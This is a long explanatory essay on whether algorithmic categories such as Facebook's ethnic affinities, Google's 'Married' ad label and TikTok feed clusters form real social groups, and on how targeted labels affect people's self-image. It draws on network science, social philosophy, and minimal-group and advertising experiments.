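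This is right within the advertising system, where a user had an African American affinity if Facebook had assigned it, much as being married is partly a matter of a registrar's act. Deleting the label didn't stop advertisers from sorting users in the same way. Phan and Wark cite research by Till Speicher and colleagues, who found that 98 per cent of the users whom Facebook listed as interested in one Spanish-language news source also had a Hispanic affinity. An advertiser who wanted to avoid Hispanic users could exclude users with that interest.

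However, the 98 per cent figure comes from comparing one Facebook label with another, so it doesn't measure how many of these readers would call themselves Hispanic. Similarly, ProPublica's experiment proved that Facebook would sell the exclusion, but didn't measure how many Black house hunters missed the advert. To find that out, researchers would have to ask a sample of users how they describe themselves, then calculate the share of labelled users who are Black and the share of Black users who have the label. The imaginary site's "beekeeper" category did badly on the first measure and well on the second.

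Phan and Wark's broader claim, that race *emerges* from the sorting, fits the Facebook case badly. Americans used these three categories long before Facebook had any data to sort, and people's race did not change when the company deleted its labels. *The algorithmic other* (Love, 2026) describes the reverse process, in which AI systems translate existing social hierarchies into calculations. Love's article, like Phan and Wark's, develops a concept and does not measure the process, but its order of events fits the Facebook case better. Phan and Wark's account would be more convincing for a cluster that had no familiar name and that outsiders later began to treat as a people.

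They also argue that discrimination makes personalisation possible, though they acknowledge that the word has two meanings. A program that recommends videos has to tell users apart, but it doesn't have to segregate them or treat some of them worse. Whether the first leads to the second is an empirical question. Where people of different races live in different places and read different newspapers, a program that sorts them by behaviour will often sort them by race as well, whatever its designers intended. How often and how accurately it does so depends on the data.

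### How a dense patch of a network became a "community"

Network scientists call the densely connected parts of a network "communities", a much warmer name than "clusters". As far as Schindler and Fuller could trace, the physicists Girvan and Newman (2001) were the first to use the word this way, in *Community structure in social and biological networks*. Sociologists had used terms such as "cliques" and "cohesive subgroups". Girvan and Newman explain that some people called the pattern "clustering", but in their field that word already meant the tendency of a person's friends to be friends with each other. They chose "community" partly to avoid the confusion.

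Their method looks for the ties *between* communities. For every pair of people, the program finds the shortest chain of friends that connects them, then counts how many of these chains use each tie. It removes the busiest tie, counts again, and repeats until no ties are left. In the example with two rings of four friends, there are 16 pairs with one person from each ring, and all of their chains pass through Dora and Hana's friendship. The next busiest ties carry eight chains each. The program therefore removes Dora and Hana's tie first, which splits the network into the two rings.

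Girvan and Newman tested their program for finding clusters on a karate club of 34 members, which the anthropologist Wayne Zachary had observed for two years. The club's instructor fell out with its administrator and left to start a new club, taking about half of the members. Using only the friendships, the program predicted which side each member would join, with one mistake. This is about as strong as evidence gets that a cluster is a social group, since the members had ties, took sides and then acted on them. The program also clearly reflected the groups and did not shape them, because nobody in the club saw its results.

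The program worked on a club that really was splitting in two. On a schedule of American college football games, it recovered most of the conferences, the leagues into which the teams are organised, but broke one in half because its teams had played nearly as many games against another conference as among themselves. The program had correctly identified which teams played each other, but this did not always match which conference they belonged to.

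Girvan and Newman wrote only that communities in a social network "might represent real social groupings". They also applied the method to a food web in Chesapeake Bay, where the communities presumably involved no sense of belonging. Two decades later, Fortunato and Newman (2022), in *20 years of network community detection*, warn that known attributes of people need not match the communities that a program finds, although the two tend to be correlated. Real groups can also go undetected, because no algorithm can find them if the network has only slightly more ties within groups than between them.

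Schindler and Fuller think the choice of the word "community" has consequences. They call it a *vague operator*, a term that is useful because different people can use it without agreeing on what it means. The algorithm is precise, but an engineer may understand its output as a dense part of a graph while a user expects companionship. X, for instance, uses the word both for sets of accounts that its program calculates and, capitalized, for groups that users run. Scholars add further meanings. In *Networked Communities and the Algorithmic Other* (2025), Valerie Steeves examines what happens between young people and others when "community is organized algorithmically". She draws on George Herbert Mead's theory that people develop a self through their dealings with others, and a dense graph alone doesn't show that such dealings take place.

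Schindler and Fuller argue that a detected community, though an abstraction, can reshape the relations it describes. A platform detects a community and recommends its members to each other. Some of them connect, which makes that part of the network denser. The next run of the detection program then finds a more sharply defined community, and the platform repeats the recommendations. Schindler and Fuller expect the network to become polarised after enough rounds.

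They support this with a diagram of the loop and surveys of how engineers build recommenders, but not with measurements from a platform. The surveys make the first step credible because they describe systems that use detected communities to suggest ties. The rest of the loop works only if people accept the suggestions, they wouldn't have met anyway, and the new ties inside communities outweigh those across them. The loop also doesn't depend on the word "community", or even on community detection, because suggesting friends of friends can make the two rings denser without any program dividing the network.

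A platform could test whether the name itself matters by inviting people to join the same set of accounts, showing half of them the heading "a community for you" and the other half "accounts with similar followers". If more people joined under the first heading and behaved more like members afterwards, that would support the part of Schindler and Fuller's argument about the word "community". If the recommendations had the same effect under both headings, that would support only the part about the calculation.

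### Who can see the label

Many categories never get a name. The sociologist Celia Lury and the anthropologist Sophie Day call these shifting sets "People Like You", from the formula "People like you like things like this". The first and last "like" refer to resemblance and the middle one to preference, and a recommender repeatedly infers each from the other, as the small video site did with Ana and Ben. Day, Lury and Ward (2023), in *Personalization*, add that people can take part in this without agreeing to. In a British study of COVID antibodies, about 30 per cent of those invited accepted, but those who ignored the invitation also supplied data. The researchers compared the two groups and tried different wording in later letters because participation was low in some age groups.

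How far a category can develop into a group depends a great deal on who knows about it. The table applies the five steps introduced at the beginning: a category, similar treatment, ties, identification, and survival without the system.

| Category | Who normally sees it | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed set of "people like you" | Nobody | Steps 1 and 2; step 3 if the system suggests the people to each other |
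| An advertising category such as Facebook's affinities | Mainly advertisers and engineers | Steps 1 and 2 |
| A listed interest or a yearly listener type | The user | Step 1, often step 2; steps 3 and 4 if users share it |
| A named group that users can join | Members and often outsiders | All five |

People can't identify with a label they have never heard of, so nobody could feel loyal to a hidden category that X derived from its optional log of the left-wing and right-wing posts each viewer receives. But people in a hidden category can still come to identify with each other if the platform keeps showing them the same videos because of it and they invent their own name. In that case the category helped to create the group, but its official name had no effect.

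People may not accept their category when they are shown it. Lury, Day and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Valuation*, built an app called Big Sister, which inferred users' personality and taste in music from their posts, and interviewed people in Chile and Britain after they had used it for two to four weeks. When the app predicted that one Chilean participant was unlikely to enjoy Latin music, the participant objected: "I mean I'm Latin." This person already belonged to a group and cited that membership to dispute the prediction. Another participant found the app's recommendations solitary, whereas a friend's recommendation would lead to a conversation about why one of them hadn't liked the song. These are a few remarks about a prototype, but they suggest that a visible label may not create ties because it describes a person without connecting her to others like her.

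The same is true of the listener types that some music services hand out at the end of the year. A type that a subscriber sees and forgets reaches step 1 but perhaps not step 2, since the service may go on recommending songs to her as before. If she posts it, friends with the same type can find her, and they might start to joke about what "we" are like. If they keep using the old name after the company replaces the types the following December, that would be a clearer sign that they have become a group.

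## Can people form a social group without knowing that they are in it?

In *Mindless Scrolls*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Kőszeghy (2024) describes looking up the categories Google used to choose adverts for him. One was "Married", though he wasn't married and had never told Google he was. Google said his activity on services such as Search and YouTube resembled that of people who had told it they were married. While he was writing the chapter, Google twice switched him between "Married" and "In a Relationship".

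Most people in this Google category have probably never heard of it. They see similar adverts because of it, but it gives them no ties to each other and no feeling of belonging. Kőszeghy nevertheless thinks that it is as much a part of social reality as marriage. Many sociologists would reply that it is only a list of people.

### Money, marriage and recognition

The philosopher John Searle was puzzled by things such as money, property, governments and marriages, which are objective facts and yet exist only because people believe in them. In Kőszeghy's account of Searle's theory, they exist because people collectively recognise them, usually by accepting a rule that anyone who meets certain conditions in a certain setting counts as having a certain status. For example, two adults who go through the right ceremony count as married, which gives them rights and duties.

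Another philosopher, Ásta, puts less weight on rules. Suppose an official marries a couple who don't meet the legal requirements, and nobody notices. Under Searle's theory, they aren't married. Ásta thinks they are, because somebody with the authority to marry people has judged them eligible. But the official has that authority only because other people recognise it, so both theories depend on collective recognition.

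The recognition need not come from the person concerned. A woman who left her country of birth as a baby may be a citizen of it without knowing, because other people accept the rule that makes her one. Under Searle's theory, people can therefore belong to a social category without knowing it. Before he attacks the theory, Kőszeghy makes it more flexible still by accepting that recognition can be unconscious, mistaken about who qualifies, or indirect. For example, a recession can happen in a country where nobody has the idea of a recession, but it requires money, which people do recognise.

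### Kőszeghy's argument

Kőszeghy calls categories like Google's "Married" *modulatory algorithmic kinds*, "modulatory" because they change as new data come in. People can move in and out, as he did, and the rule for membership can change too, because the program keeps learning from the behaviour of people who say they are married. If those people began searching for cats, the category might gradually become something more like "cat lovers" while keeping its name.

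His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Google's "Married" is a real kind and not an arbitrary collection, because its members have many properties in common.
2. It exists without collective recognition, since data and code are enough to maintain it.
3. A kind is social if it depends on minds in some way, depends on being represented, and has consequences for whole groups of people.
4. Google's "Married" meets all three conditions.
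5. Some social kinds therefore exist without collective recognition.

The first premise uses an idea from John Stuart Mill. Horses share many properties besides the ones we recognise them by, so knowing that an animal is a horse lets us predict much about it. The things on someone's desk, by contrast, may share little except being there. Kőszeghy doesn't measure how well the category "Married" predicts anything, but its use in advertising suggests that it predicts something. He is unmarried, but that isn't a counterexample, because the category follows a pattern of online behaviour. It would fail the test if its members shared little besides that pattern.

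For the second premise, Kőszeghy imagines that everyone stops having beliefs and experiences but goes on behaving as before. If Searle is right, money and marriages would no longer exist, but Google's program would continue to sort users. Little would change if everybody knew about the category either, because the program would still assign people to it by their behaviour.

Kőszeghy meets the condition that a social kind must depend on minds by appealing to the minds of the engineers who built the system. The engineers' decisions are part of what defines each category in a tax program with handwritten rules, but he argues that in a system that learns, their decisions only cause the categories, which can develop in ways no engineer intended. He cites the journalist Alexis Madrigal's investigation of how Netflix classifies films. Madrigal found that two actors from the 1950s series *Perry Mason*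 ranked above Meryl Streep in Netflix's data, and the engineer in charge could not explain why.

A defender of Searle could answer that Google's "Married" category, like a recession, can exist without anyone recognising it but depends on things that people do recognise. Kőszeghy anticipates part of this answer. He points out that the category could outlive marriage, because it is based on behaviour, and that some programs form clusters without starting from a familiar category. In one study he describes, researchers sorted more than 10,000 Twitter users into 20 clusters by the words they used, without giving the program the users' genders.

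These replies show that a category's content need not come from anything people already recognise, but its consequences can still depend on recognition. Being "Married" makes a difference because companies pay Google to show adverts to certain people, and companies and money both depend on recognition. Without companies and money, the program might still attach the word to profiles, but it is hard to see who would gain or lose. Kőszeghy says that a system outside all recognised institutions is conceivable, and it may be. But his third premise requires large consequences, and in his own examples these come through employers, lenders, advertisers and the state.

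Kőszeghy and Searle's followers disagree most clearly about the third premise. Kőszeghy chose its conditions to separate social things from mountains and from purely individual matters. Someone who thinks that recognition makes a thing social will reject those conditions, and inspecting Google's servers could not show who is right.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that "Married" users form a social group. Money and recessions are social kinds too, but neither has members who could meet. Kőszeghy makes a similar point by adapting Hacking's two claims about multiple personality. There were no Google-married people in 1950 and there are many today, but being Google-married is still not a way to be a person.

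### Classes on paper

Sociologists had a version of this dispute about social class long before Google. *The Social Space and the Genesis of Groups* (Bourdieu, 1985) criticises Marxists for treating workers whom a theory puts in one class as if they were already a group, or for assuming that they would become one as conditions matured or a party made them aware of their class.

Bourdieu pictures society as a space in which each person's position depends partly on how much "capital" they have, which for him includes education, connections and prestige as well as money. It also depends on the mix, so a professor and a shopkeeper with equal totals can be far apart. A sociologist can draw a line around people who are close together and call them a class. This is a "class on paper", comparable to a zoologist's classification. It helps to predict what they will do, including whom they will marry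 and which clubs they will join, but it is not a group that can act. At most it is a "probable class", a set of people who would be easier to organise than others.

This space looks much like the embeddings that recommenders use. But Bourdieu's dimensions are resources that shape how people live, so neighbours in his space tend to have similar interests to defend. Neighbours in a video app's space might share only a fondness for old radios, so his reasons for expecting neighbours to organise don't automatically apply to them. Even in Bourdieu's space, neighbours don't always organise together. They may be rivals, and workers may side with their bosses in an international crisis.

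Somebody has to turn a probable class into a group. Until then, Bourdieu writes, people's worries have only a "serial existence", meaning that thousands of people may have the same anxiety, but each has it privately. People who can put that anxiety into words for everyone have "the power to make groups". In traditional Kabylia, a region of Algeria, poets did this in times of crisis, which gave them the political standing of warlords or ambassadors.

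Bourdieu also argues that a name has this power only if people accept the authority of whoever gives it. An insult expresses one person's opinion, and its target can return it, while a title from the state is valid everywhere. This comparison doesn't apply to Google's "Married" category, because Google doesn't announce it to anyone. The category can't give people a common cause, though it can affect which adverts they see.

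### Categories without groups

The sociologist Rogers Brubaker distinguishes even more sharply between categories and groups. In *Ethnicity without groups*, he criticises "groupism", the habit of treating ethnic groups, races and nations as unified entities with their own interests and will. Members of a group in the full sense interact, recognise each other, feel solidarity and can act together. Even on a less demanding definition, he argues, a category is only a possible basis for a group. He adds, following Max Weber, that people don't create a group merely by applying a category to themselves. By this standard, a woman who watches "no sabo" videos and privately calls herself a no sabo kid has identified with a category but hasn't yet become part of a group.

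Brubaker suggests studying "groupness", which can rise and fall over time or never appear, instead of asking whether a group exists. Ethnic leaders often try to unite their group by talking as if it were already united, and sometimes this works. Researchers who study only the successes will conclude that the world is full of tightly knit ethnic groups. Researchers who study social media can make the same mistake. The no sabo kids are interesting because the videos seem to have produced some groupness, but there may be thousands of clusters in which none ever developed.

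Categories can still do harm. Brubaker stresses that organisations use them to exclude people, and that race can have overwhelming power even though races don't exist as solid blocks. He could accept most of what Kőszeghy says about Google's "Married" category, including that it is real and has effects, but still deny that the people in it are a group.

People can belong to a group without having noticed it. Night-shift workers who cover for each other already know each other and expect things of each other, even if they have never thought of themselves as a group. If someone told them that they were one, they would probably agree. By contrast, a user whom Google categorizes as "Married" could learn of the category and still not know anyone else in it.

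### Clusters that keep changing

Unlike Google's "Married", the categories that Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche (2023) examine in *On phantom publics, clusters, and collectives* may not have a stable name. One of their examples is ETIAS, a European Union system for screening travellers, which was under construction when they wrote. Officials planned to look for characteristics associated with problems such as overstaying or being refused entry, turn them into risk indicators, and keep revising these as new data arrived. Travellers who match the indicators at a given moment form what they call a "cluster", a temporary pattern in the data.

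Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche argue that algorithmic clusters resist stable representation and social recognition. The fixed categories of older statistics could be unjust, but people could dispute them publicly or rally around them. It is much harder to say "we" on behalf of an unnamed pattern that may be different next month. Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche hope for "fugitive, opaque, and experimental collectivities", ways of being together that do not depend on official recognition, rather than a return to the old categories.

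Their evidence about borders comes mostly from regulations and policy documents, which show how officials intend to sort travellers but not how travellers react. People who can't see the cluster they are in may still notice its effects on them. Suppose several hundred applicants whom the system has refused find each other in an online forum. Even if the rule that led to their refusals has since changed, they could organise around having been refused, without ever learning which of their characteristics the system had used.

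According to the two-step flow theory, developed for traditional mass media, media messages reach many people through opinion leaders in their own circles. In *Algorithmic Personalization and the Two-Step Flow of Communication*, the communication scholar Oren Soffer argues that algorithms now act as gatekeepers much as opinion leaders did. The groups in the original theory were "relatively solid" sets of family, friends and colleagues, but now they are "much more liquid" and change with the data. Randazzo and Ammari (2025), in *Kintsugi-Inspired Design*, quote Soffer's term for these newer groups, "liquid social categories".

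A family changes more slowly than an algorithmic cluster, and its members also know each other, but these two features don't have to occur together. The crowd at a demonstration changes from minute to minute, but the people in it can see each other and act together. People born on a Tuesday form a fixed category and have never acted together. A set of people can therefore change constantly and still be a group. Constant change would prevent any sense of "we" in a cluster only if its members also had no way of finding each other.

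### Can a category that changes every hour loop?

Hacking's looping effect, in which people change in response to a classification and the classification changes in turn, seems to take time. If a platform revises a category every hour, its meaning changes before anyone can learn it. But whether this prevents looping depends largely on what the platform revises.

Suppose an app gives each user a score for interest in old radios, recalculates it every hour, and puts everyone above 0.75 in a category. A user whose score varies between 0.73 and 0.77 may enter and leave the category several times a day. But if the app chooses her videos using the score itself, not the category, her feed will hardly change. Even though her membership is unstable, the app treats her consistently, and she has months to respond to that treatment.

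The rule can also change while the name stays the same, as happened with multiple personality. People can keep responding to a category as its meaning shifts if it has a lasting public name, so frequent revision alone doesn't rule out looping. Google's "Married" category also has a lasting name, but few of the people in the category ever see that name.

People can also respond to sorting that has no name. *Algorithmic Subjectivities* (Baumer, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) discusses Facebook users who "like" a post and then hide it, both approving of the post and demoting it. The feed can change in response, but none of this requires users to think of themselves as a particular kind of person.

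Looping in Hacking's sense does require people to know that they are in the group, so they need a description of it that lasts long enough for them to live by. The platform doesn't have to provide one. Users who have named their own part of the app can start to act in keeping with that name and post different videos, which changes what the program learns about them, even if the program's own categories never last more than an hour.

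### Ten thousand strangers with the same feed

Suppose an app with no comments or view counts shows 10,000 people exactly the same feed of videos about repairing old radios. Nobody has named the feed, and none of the 10,000 ever learns that the others exist. According to MediaCat's *Social media is now three distinct categories*, researchers at the University of Amsterdam think social media has split into three types. One of these, "algorithmically governed broadcasting platforms", is close to this example, although real apps are rarely this isolating.

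The theories describe these people differently:

| Theory | What the 10,000 are | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | People with no shared status | Others accept a rule that gives them one |
| Kőszeghy | Members of a social kind, if the system represents them as a class and this has wide effects | The system stops representing them as a class |
| Bourdieu | A class on paper, and a probable class if they also have similar resources | Someone speaks for them and they accept it |
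| Brubaker | A category | They begin to interact and feel solidarity |
| Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche | A cluster that cannot recognise itself | They find a way of being together outside the system's terms |
| Soffer | A liquid group | Their data or behaviour changes |

Kőszeghy's answer depends on how the app works. The feed that X introduced in 2026 gives each user a position in a space and keeps no list of groups. If the radio fans merely have similar positions, the system may not represent them as a class, in which case they would not meet his condition that a social kind must be represented. An advertiser could then create the kind by asking the app to pick out "radio fans", without any of the 10,000 noticing.

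Kőszeghy and a follower of Searle could agree on everything the app does and its users know, and still disagree about whether the category is social. They would be disagreeing about how to use the word "social", although this affects what philosophers of society think they should study. Whether to call the 10,000 a liquid group or a category is also a question about words, as long as both sides accept that none of the 10,000 knows of any other.

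Other differences would appear if the app introduced the users to each other. If a shared feed makes people easier to organise, the 10,000 should be more likely to join a radio club and stay in it than randomly chosen users who like radios just as much but have watched different videos. Bourdieu expects groups that cut across large differences in wealth and education to be less stable, so a club of retired technicians should outlast one that mixes technicians with bank directors, even if the members of both had the same feed.

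Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche's argument suggests that frequent revision of the category should also matter. Suppose the app introduced some users to a fixed set of people for three months and others to a set that it reshuffled every day. The users with the reshuffled set should develop a much weaker sense of "we". Brubaker would look more at whether anyone tried to organise the users, and would expect some attempts to fail under both arrangements. If the reshuffled users came to feel like a group just as often as the others, the main obstacle for the original 10,000 would be that the app hid them from each other, and a comment section might be enough to remove it.

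## Does being sorted by a machine change how people see themselves?

The 10,000 radio fans could not feel like a group because nobody had told them they shared a feed. For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied the opposite situation by dividing strangers by something trivial, telling each person which group they are in, and seeing what changes.

### Strangers in two groups

The best-known of these studies are Henri Tajfel's *minimal group* experiments from the early 1970s. Tajfel and his colleagues gave schoolboys a trivial task, such as estimating numbers of dots or choosing between abstract paintings. They told each boy that his answers put him in one of two groups, but they had actually assigned the boys at random. The boys never met as groups. Each boy then privately divided money between other boys and could not keep any of it.

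The boys were often fair, but they also tended to give more to their own group. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* (Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues, 2016) points out that Tajfel thought another result more important. The boys would accept less money for their own group if this put it further ahead of the other one. Suppose a boy can give 19 pence to a member of his group and 25 to a member of the other, or 12 and 11. Both recipients get more under the first option, but a boy who wants his group to win picks the second. Tajfel and Turner explained this by proposing that people define themselves partly by a category, even an imposed one, and want it to compare well with others. The boys could compare the two groups only by how much money each received.

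Tajfel and Turner expected categories to have this effect under two conditions, when people cannot move to the other group and when the ranking of the groups is open to change. Members of a low-status group who see the ranking as fair and permanent sometimes favour the higher-status group. Many algorithmic categories do not meet the first condition, since a user may be able to leave one by watching different videos for a week. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect them to have weaker effects.

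Other psychologists doubted that the category alone caused the bias. Each boy's own earnings depended on what the others gave him, so he might favour his own group because he expected its members to do the same for him. Rabbie, Schot and Visser tested this by telling participants whose gifts they would receive. Those who would get money only from the other group gave most to the other group. In other experiments the bias disappeared when the experimenter paid everyone a fixed sum, or when participants heard that the other group had favoured them in earlier rounds.

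Some results support Tajfel. Simpson had pairs of people play a game in turns. The second player moved last, so they had no reason to fear the other player's response or hope for a favour in return, but second players still treated their own group better. Yamagishi and Mifune replied that these players might be protecting their reputation. They gave one person money to share with another, and the bias disappeared when the recipient didn't know which group the giver belonged to. Gaertner and Insko found that women favoured their own group whether or not their rewards depended on other people, while men did so only when their rewards depended on others.

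Durrheim and colleagues conclude that the two explanations are too entangled to separate, because putting people in a category is enough to make them expect something from each other. This seems right for the laboratory, where participants know the others have money to hand out. But users an app puts in the same category usually have nothing to give each other and nobody to impress. If expected favours and reputation explain most of the bias, a bare label on a profile should produce much less of it than Tajfel's experiments suggest.

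How researchers form the groups may matter too. In *A Comparison of Minimal Group Induction Procedures*, Pinter and Greenwald (2010) cite experiments in which people favoured their own group less when they knew they had been assigned at random than when they were told the groups reflected their tastes, though another experiment found no difference. In their own two experiments, every method they tested had similar effects on how participants divided bonus money and what participants said about the groups.

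In one of these methods, students were not told that they belonged to a group. They spent 45 seconds memorising the names of five members of a "Red" or "Green" group, then sorted names and words on a computer as fast as they could, a test of how closely people associate one thing with another. They linked the group they had memorised with themselves, and with pleasant words, more strongly than students who had supposedly been grouped by taste linked theirs.

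Memorising names is closer to what a feed does than Tajfel's procedure. A woman who sees the same five people on her screen every evening might come to associate them with herself before anyone names the group. But the first experiment had only 13 people in the memorising condition, and quick sorting doesn't mean a person would help anyone. In an earlier experiment by Pinter and Greenwald, the effect was also limited when the names belonged to students from a rival university.

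### A machine that can see inside

Tajfel's boys thought their groups depended on their answers to a simple task. Many people believe that apps have much deeper insight into them, and the psychologists Xin Yang and Yarrow Dunham tested whether this kind of belief matters. Scientific American's *In-Group Favoritism Is Difficult to Change* describes their two studies with children aged five to eight. Each child put a hand on a machine, which assigned them to a green or an orange group. The researchers told half of the children that the machine could look deep inside them and find their true group, and told the others that it chose at random.

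The first story made the children more likely to think that members of their group would share a hobby, that they would stay in the group even if they changed their coloured stickers, and that they would have more friends in it as adults. But it did not change how much they favoured the group. Under both stories, children liked their own group more, were keener to play with its members, thought them more similar to themselves, and gave them more.

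Some children may not have understood what "random" meant, so in the second study the researchers demonstrated with a real coin. After the machine had given its answer, they also told children in the random condition that the lab had run out of materials in that colour, and moved them to the other group. These children felt less similar to their group and preferred it less strongly than the children who thought the machine had seen inside them, but they were just as likely to give their own group more stickers.

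The sticker test may have picked up a mild preference. The children had 1, 3 or 5 stickers and had to give them all away, so they could never divide them equally. A child with no strong feelings might still give the extra sticker to her own colour.

Even so, users might not need to believe that a platform's algorithm understands them to start favouring others with the same label. They would still need to know their label. Every child in these studies knew theirs, but most people in Google's "Married" category probably don't know they are in it.

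### Adverts that describe the reader

Beliefs about the machine matter much more for how people see themselves. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, studied adverts that companies target at people based on their online behaviour. If a person knows that a company chose to show her an advert for an elegant restaurant after studying her browsing, she may take it as a judgement that she has sophisticated tastes, even though the advert doesn't describe her. Summers and colleagues call this an *implied social label*.

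The researchers ran four experiments with fictitious targeting. In the first, 188 students spent ten minutes online and then saw an advert for Eatery 21, an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advert reflected their browsing, told others that it reflected facts such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no reason for it, according to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016).

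The second experiment used a luxury watch and 197 people, and the third an environmentally friendly speaker. The fourth used a brand of hot chocolate and 269 adults, and presented the drink as suited either to the outdoors or to staying in. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?* gives average scores, including these:

| Advert | What people rated | Believed that their behaviour had prompted the advert | Did not |
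|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | How likely they were to buy a discount coupon | 4.18 | 3.56 |
| Luxury watch | How sophisticated they were | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| Environmentally friendly speaker | How green their habits were | 4.71 | 4.44 |
| Hot chocolate for staying in, shown to people with little interest in the outdoors | How outdoorsy they were | 2.23 | 3.71 |

The restaurant, watch and hot chocolate scores are on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who thought the restaurant had chosen them for their age and gender rated their interest in the coupon at 3.39, no higher than students who had heard nothing about targeting. Merely thinking about the trait was not enough either. In the watch experiment, people whom the researchers had prompted to think about sophistication before the advert rated their own sophistication at 4.54, well below people who believed the advert had been targeted at them.

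The speaker produced the smallest difference in the table, but it may have affected more than questionnaire answers. In *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, an article for a general audience in The Conversation, the researchers report that people who believed in the targeting were also more interested in donating to an environmental charity.

The largest difference is in the last row. People who already cared little for the outdoors rated themselves almost 1.5 points less outdoorsy when they thought their own behaviour had prompted an advert about staying in. According to Ohio State University, outdoor adverts had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities. The labels therefore seem to have pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. In the terms used for groups, this effect is closer to stabilising than constitutive.

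Summers and colleagues say that a label must be accurate to work, in that it must plausibly fit what a person has done before. But no program had analysed anyone's browsing in the experiments, so what mattered was whether the label seemed right to the person. On a real platform, a false but flattering label could therefore work, and a correct one would probably fail if the user found it absurd.

People also have to know that an advert is targeted for it to have this effect. Online advertisers mark targeted adverts with a small blue triangle, the AdChoices icon, but few people understood it at the time. In *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves*, Oetting cites surveys in which between 6 and 37 per cent of people recognised the icon. Most targeted adverts may therefore have had no such effect. TikTok users, by contrast, can tell from the name "For You" that the app selects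 the videos for each viewer.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the four studies, which could address two weaknesses. The researchers asked their questions soon after people had seen the adverts, so the change may have lasted no longer than the session. Some participants may also have worked out what the researchers hoped to find, which would be easy for someone asked how sophisticated she is just after hearing that an advert for a "sophisticated" watch matches her behaviour.

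### Labels that people do not want

"Sophisticated" and "green" are compliments, and people might be less willing to accept an insult. Petro tested this in a master's thesis, *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (2020). She asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to send in their Instagram data, supposedly to train a new advertising system, and deleted the data at once. Most of the students then saw an advert for ClassPass, an app for booking fitness classes, with one of two captions. The kind caption invited them to keep up their workouts during the pandemic, and the insulting one began "Being at home all day is no excuse to be lazy!" Petro told half of these students that the system had matched the advert to them, and the other half that it had failed to read their data and was showing adverts at random.

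She then asked all 120 participants how they felt about their appearance. Being told that the advert matched their data had a different effect depending on the caption, which she takes as some support for the idea that an unfavourable advert can temporarily change how people see themselves. But her cover story had largely failed. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how personal the advert seemed, students told that it matched their data gave it 4.05 and those told that it was random gave it 3.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

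The cover story worked for the kind caption, with scores of 4.38 and 3.33. The order was reversed for the unkind caption, at 3.74 and 4.08, though this gap too could easily be due to chance. People may readily believe that a compliment was meant for them, and look for reasons why an insult wasn't. Petro's sample was also selective, because only 145 of the 298 students who started the study sent their data, and several of the others told her they had second thoughts about sharing it. Those who stayed may have been unusually relaxed about what platforms infer.

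Other work that Petro describes suggests that people put considerable trust in algorithms. In a 2018 study by Eslami and colleagues, many people who found wrong interests in their advertising profiles looked for reasons for them rather than simply concluding that the algorithm had made a mistake. They were satisfied with a wrong interest if it was one they would have been proud to have. In another 2018 study, French gave women career recommendations supposedly derived from their Facebook data, and the recommendations influenced how the women saw themselves. The effect was greater when a woman thought the advice reflected something about her than when she attributed it to the system or to other users. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a paper on AI systems in workplaces, also reports that the influence of such feedback depends on what people think caused it. Petro looked for the same pattern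 with her fitness advert but did not find it.

A label can hurt even people who did not get it. Morgan's *Behind the label* describes how users of the Chinese app WeChat protested when they did not receive an advert for BMW cars. They complained, in the Financial Times's words, of "the humiliation of having their data mined and then ignored". The difference between rich and poor already existed, but users seemed to learn from BMW's adverts which side of it the company had put them on.

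### Did the feed find an identity or make one?

In these experiments, the researchers chose which label each person received, so any difference that followed is probably due to the label. Researchers who interview TikTok users can rarely tell whether the feed or the identity changed first, because the two have been changing together for years.

Lee and colleagues interviewed 24 TikTok users, including the woman who watched "no sabo" videos. They compare the app's personalisation to a many-faced crystal rather than a single-faced mirror. The comparison fits a user who sees several sides of herself in her feed and recognises some of them in strangers. The interviews are good evidence that people use the feed to think about who they are. But they cannot show whether the same people would have seen themselves differently without it, because nobody recorded how they described themselves beforehand.

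Karizat and colleagues studied what TikTok users believe about how the algorithm treats identities, including marginalised ones, and how those users resist it. *Making Sense of Audience Change* cites their work among other research on such beliefs. A user's belief that the app hides people like her can affect what she posts and whom she feels close to, even if the belief is wrong. Evidence about beliefs is therefore useful for studying identity, but it doesn't show what the recommender did.

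The Conversation's *Teens see social media algorithms as accurate reflections of themselves, study finds* describes interviews with people aged 13 to 17, who regarded personalised content as a reliable reflection of themselves. A longer excerpt, published by Interaksyon under the same title, explains that when something in the feed didn't fit, they put it down to a glitch or to a video they had once watched by accident. A feed will look accurate to anyone who dismisses whatever doesn't fit, and it would look fairly accurate to these teenagers even if it showed them a mixture of popular videos.

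Adults can go further and trust the record over their own memory. The 14 people who tested *Algorithmic Mirror* saw maps of what they had watched on YouTube. The maps reminded ten of them of videos they had watched, including some they had forgotten, and one participant was surprised by "the gap between my perception and my actual self". That participant was treating the viewing history as the actual self. But a viewing history, like Ana's and Ben's, also depends on what the recommender offered, because it records what a person chose from those options.

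The strongest claims that a feed discovered something about a person come from LGBTQ+ users who felt that it recognised them before they recognised themselves. A study led by the legal scholar Justin Ellis, which the University of Newcastle reported in July 2026, calls this "algorithmic outing". A platform infers that a person is queer and makes it visible through recommendations before the person has come out to themselves or to others. The term covers both private self-discovery, as when a man slowly realises something while alone with his phone, and exposure to others, as when the same videos appear while he is on a bus and other passengers may learn about him. Some of the people interviewed found this exposure frightening.

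The 20 participants were aged 18 to 60 and lived in two Australian cities. Out's *The first one to know you're gay?* (2026) describes one of them, a 25-year-old lesbian from Newcastle, who used a profile without her name to watch videos and posted nothing. This helped her work out who she was. She seems to have been asking that question already, and the app responded to what she watched. Saying that the algorithm found or made her identity would leave out most of what she did.

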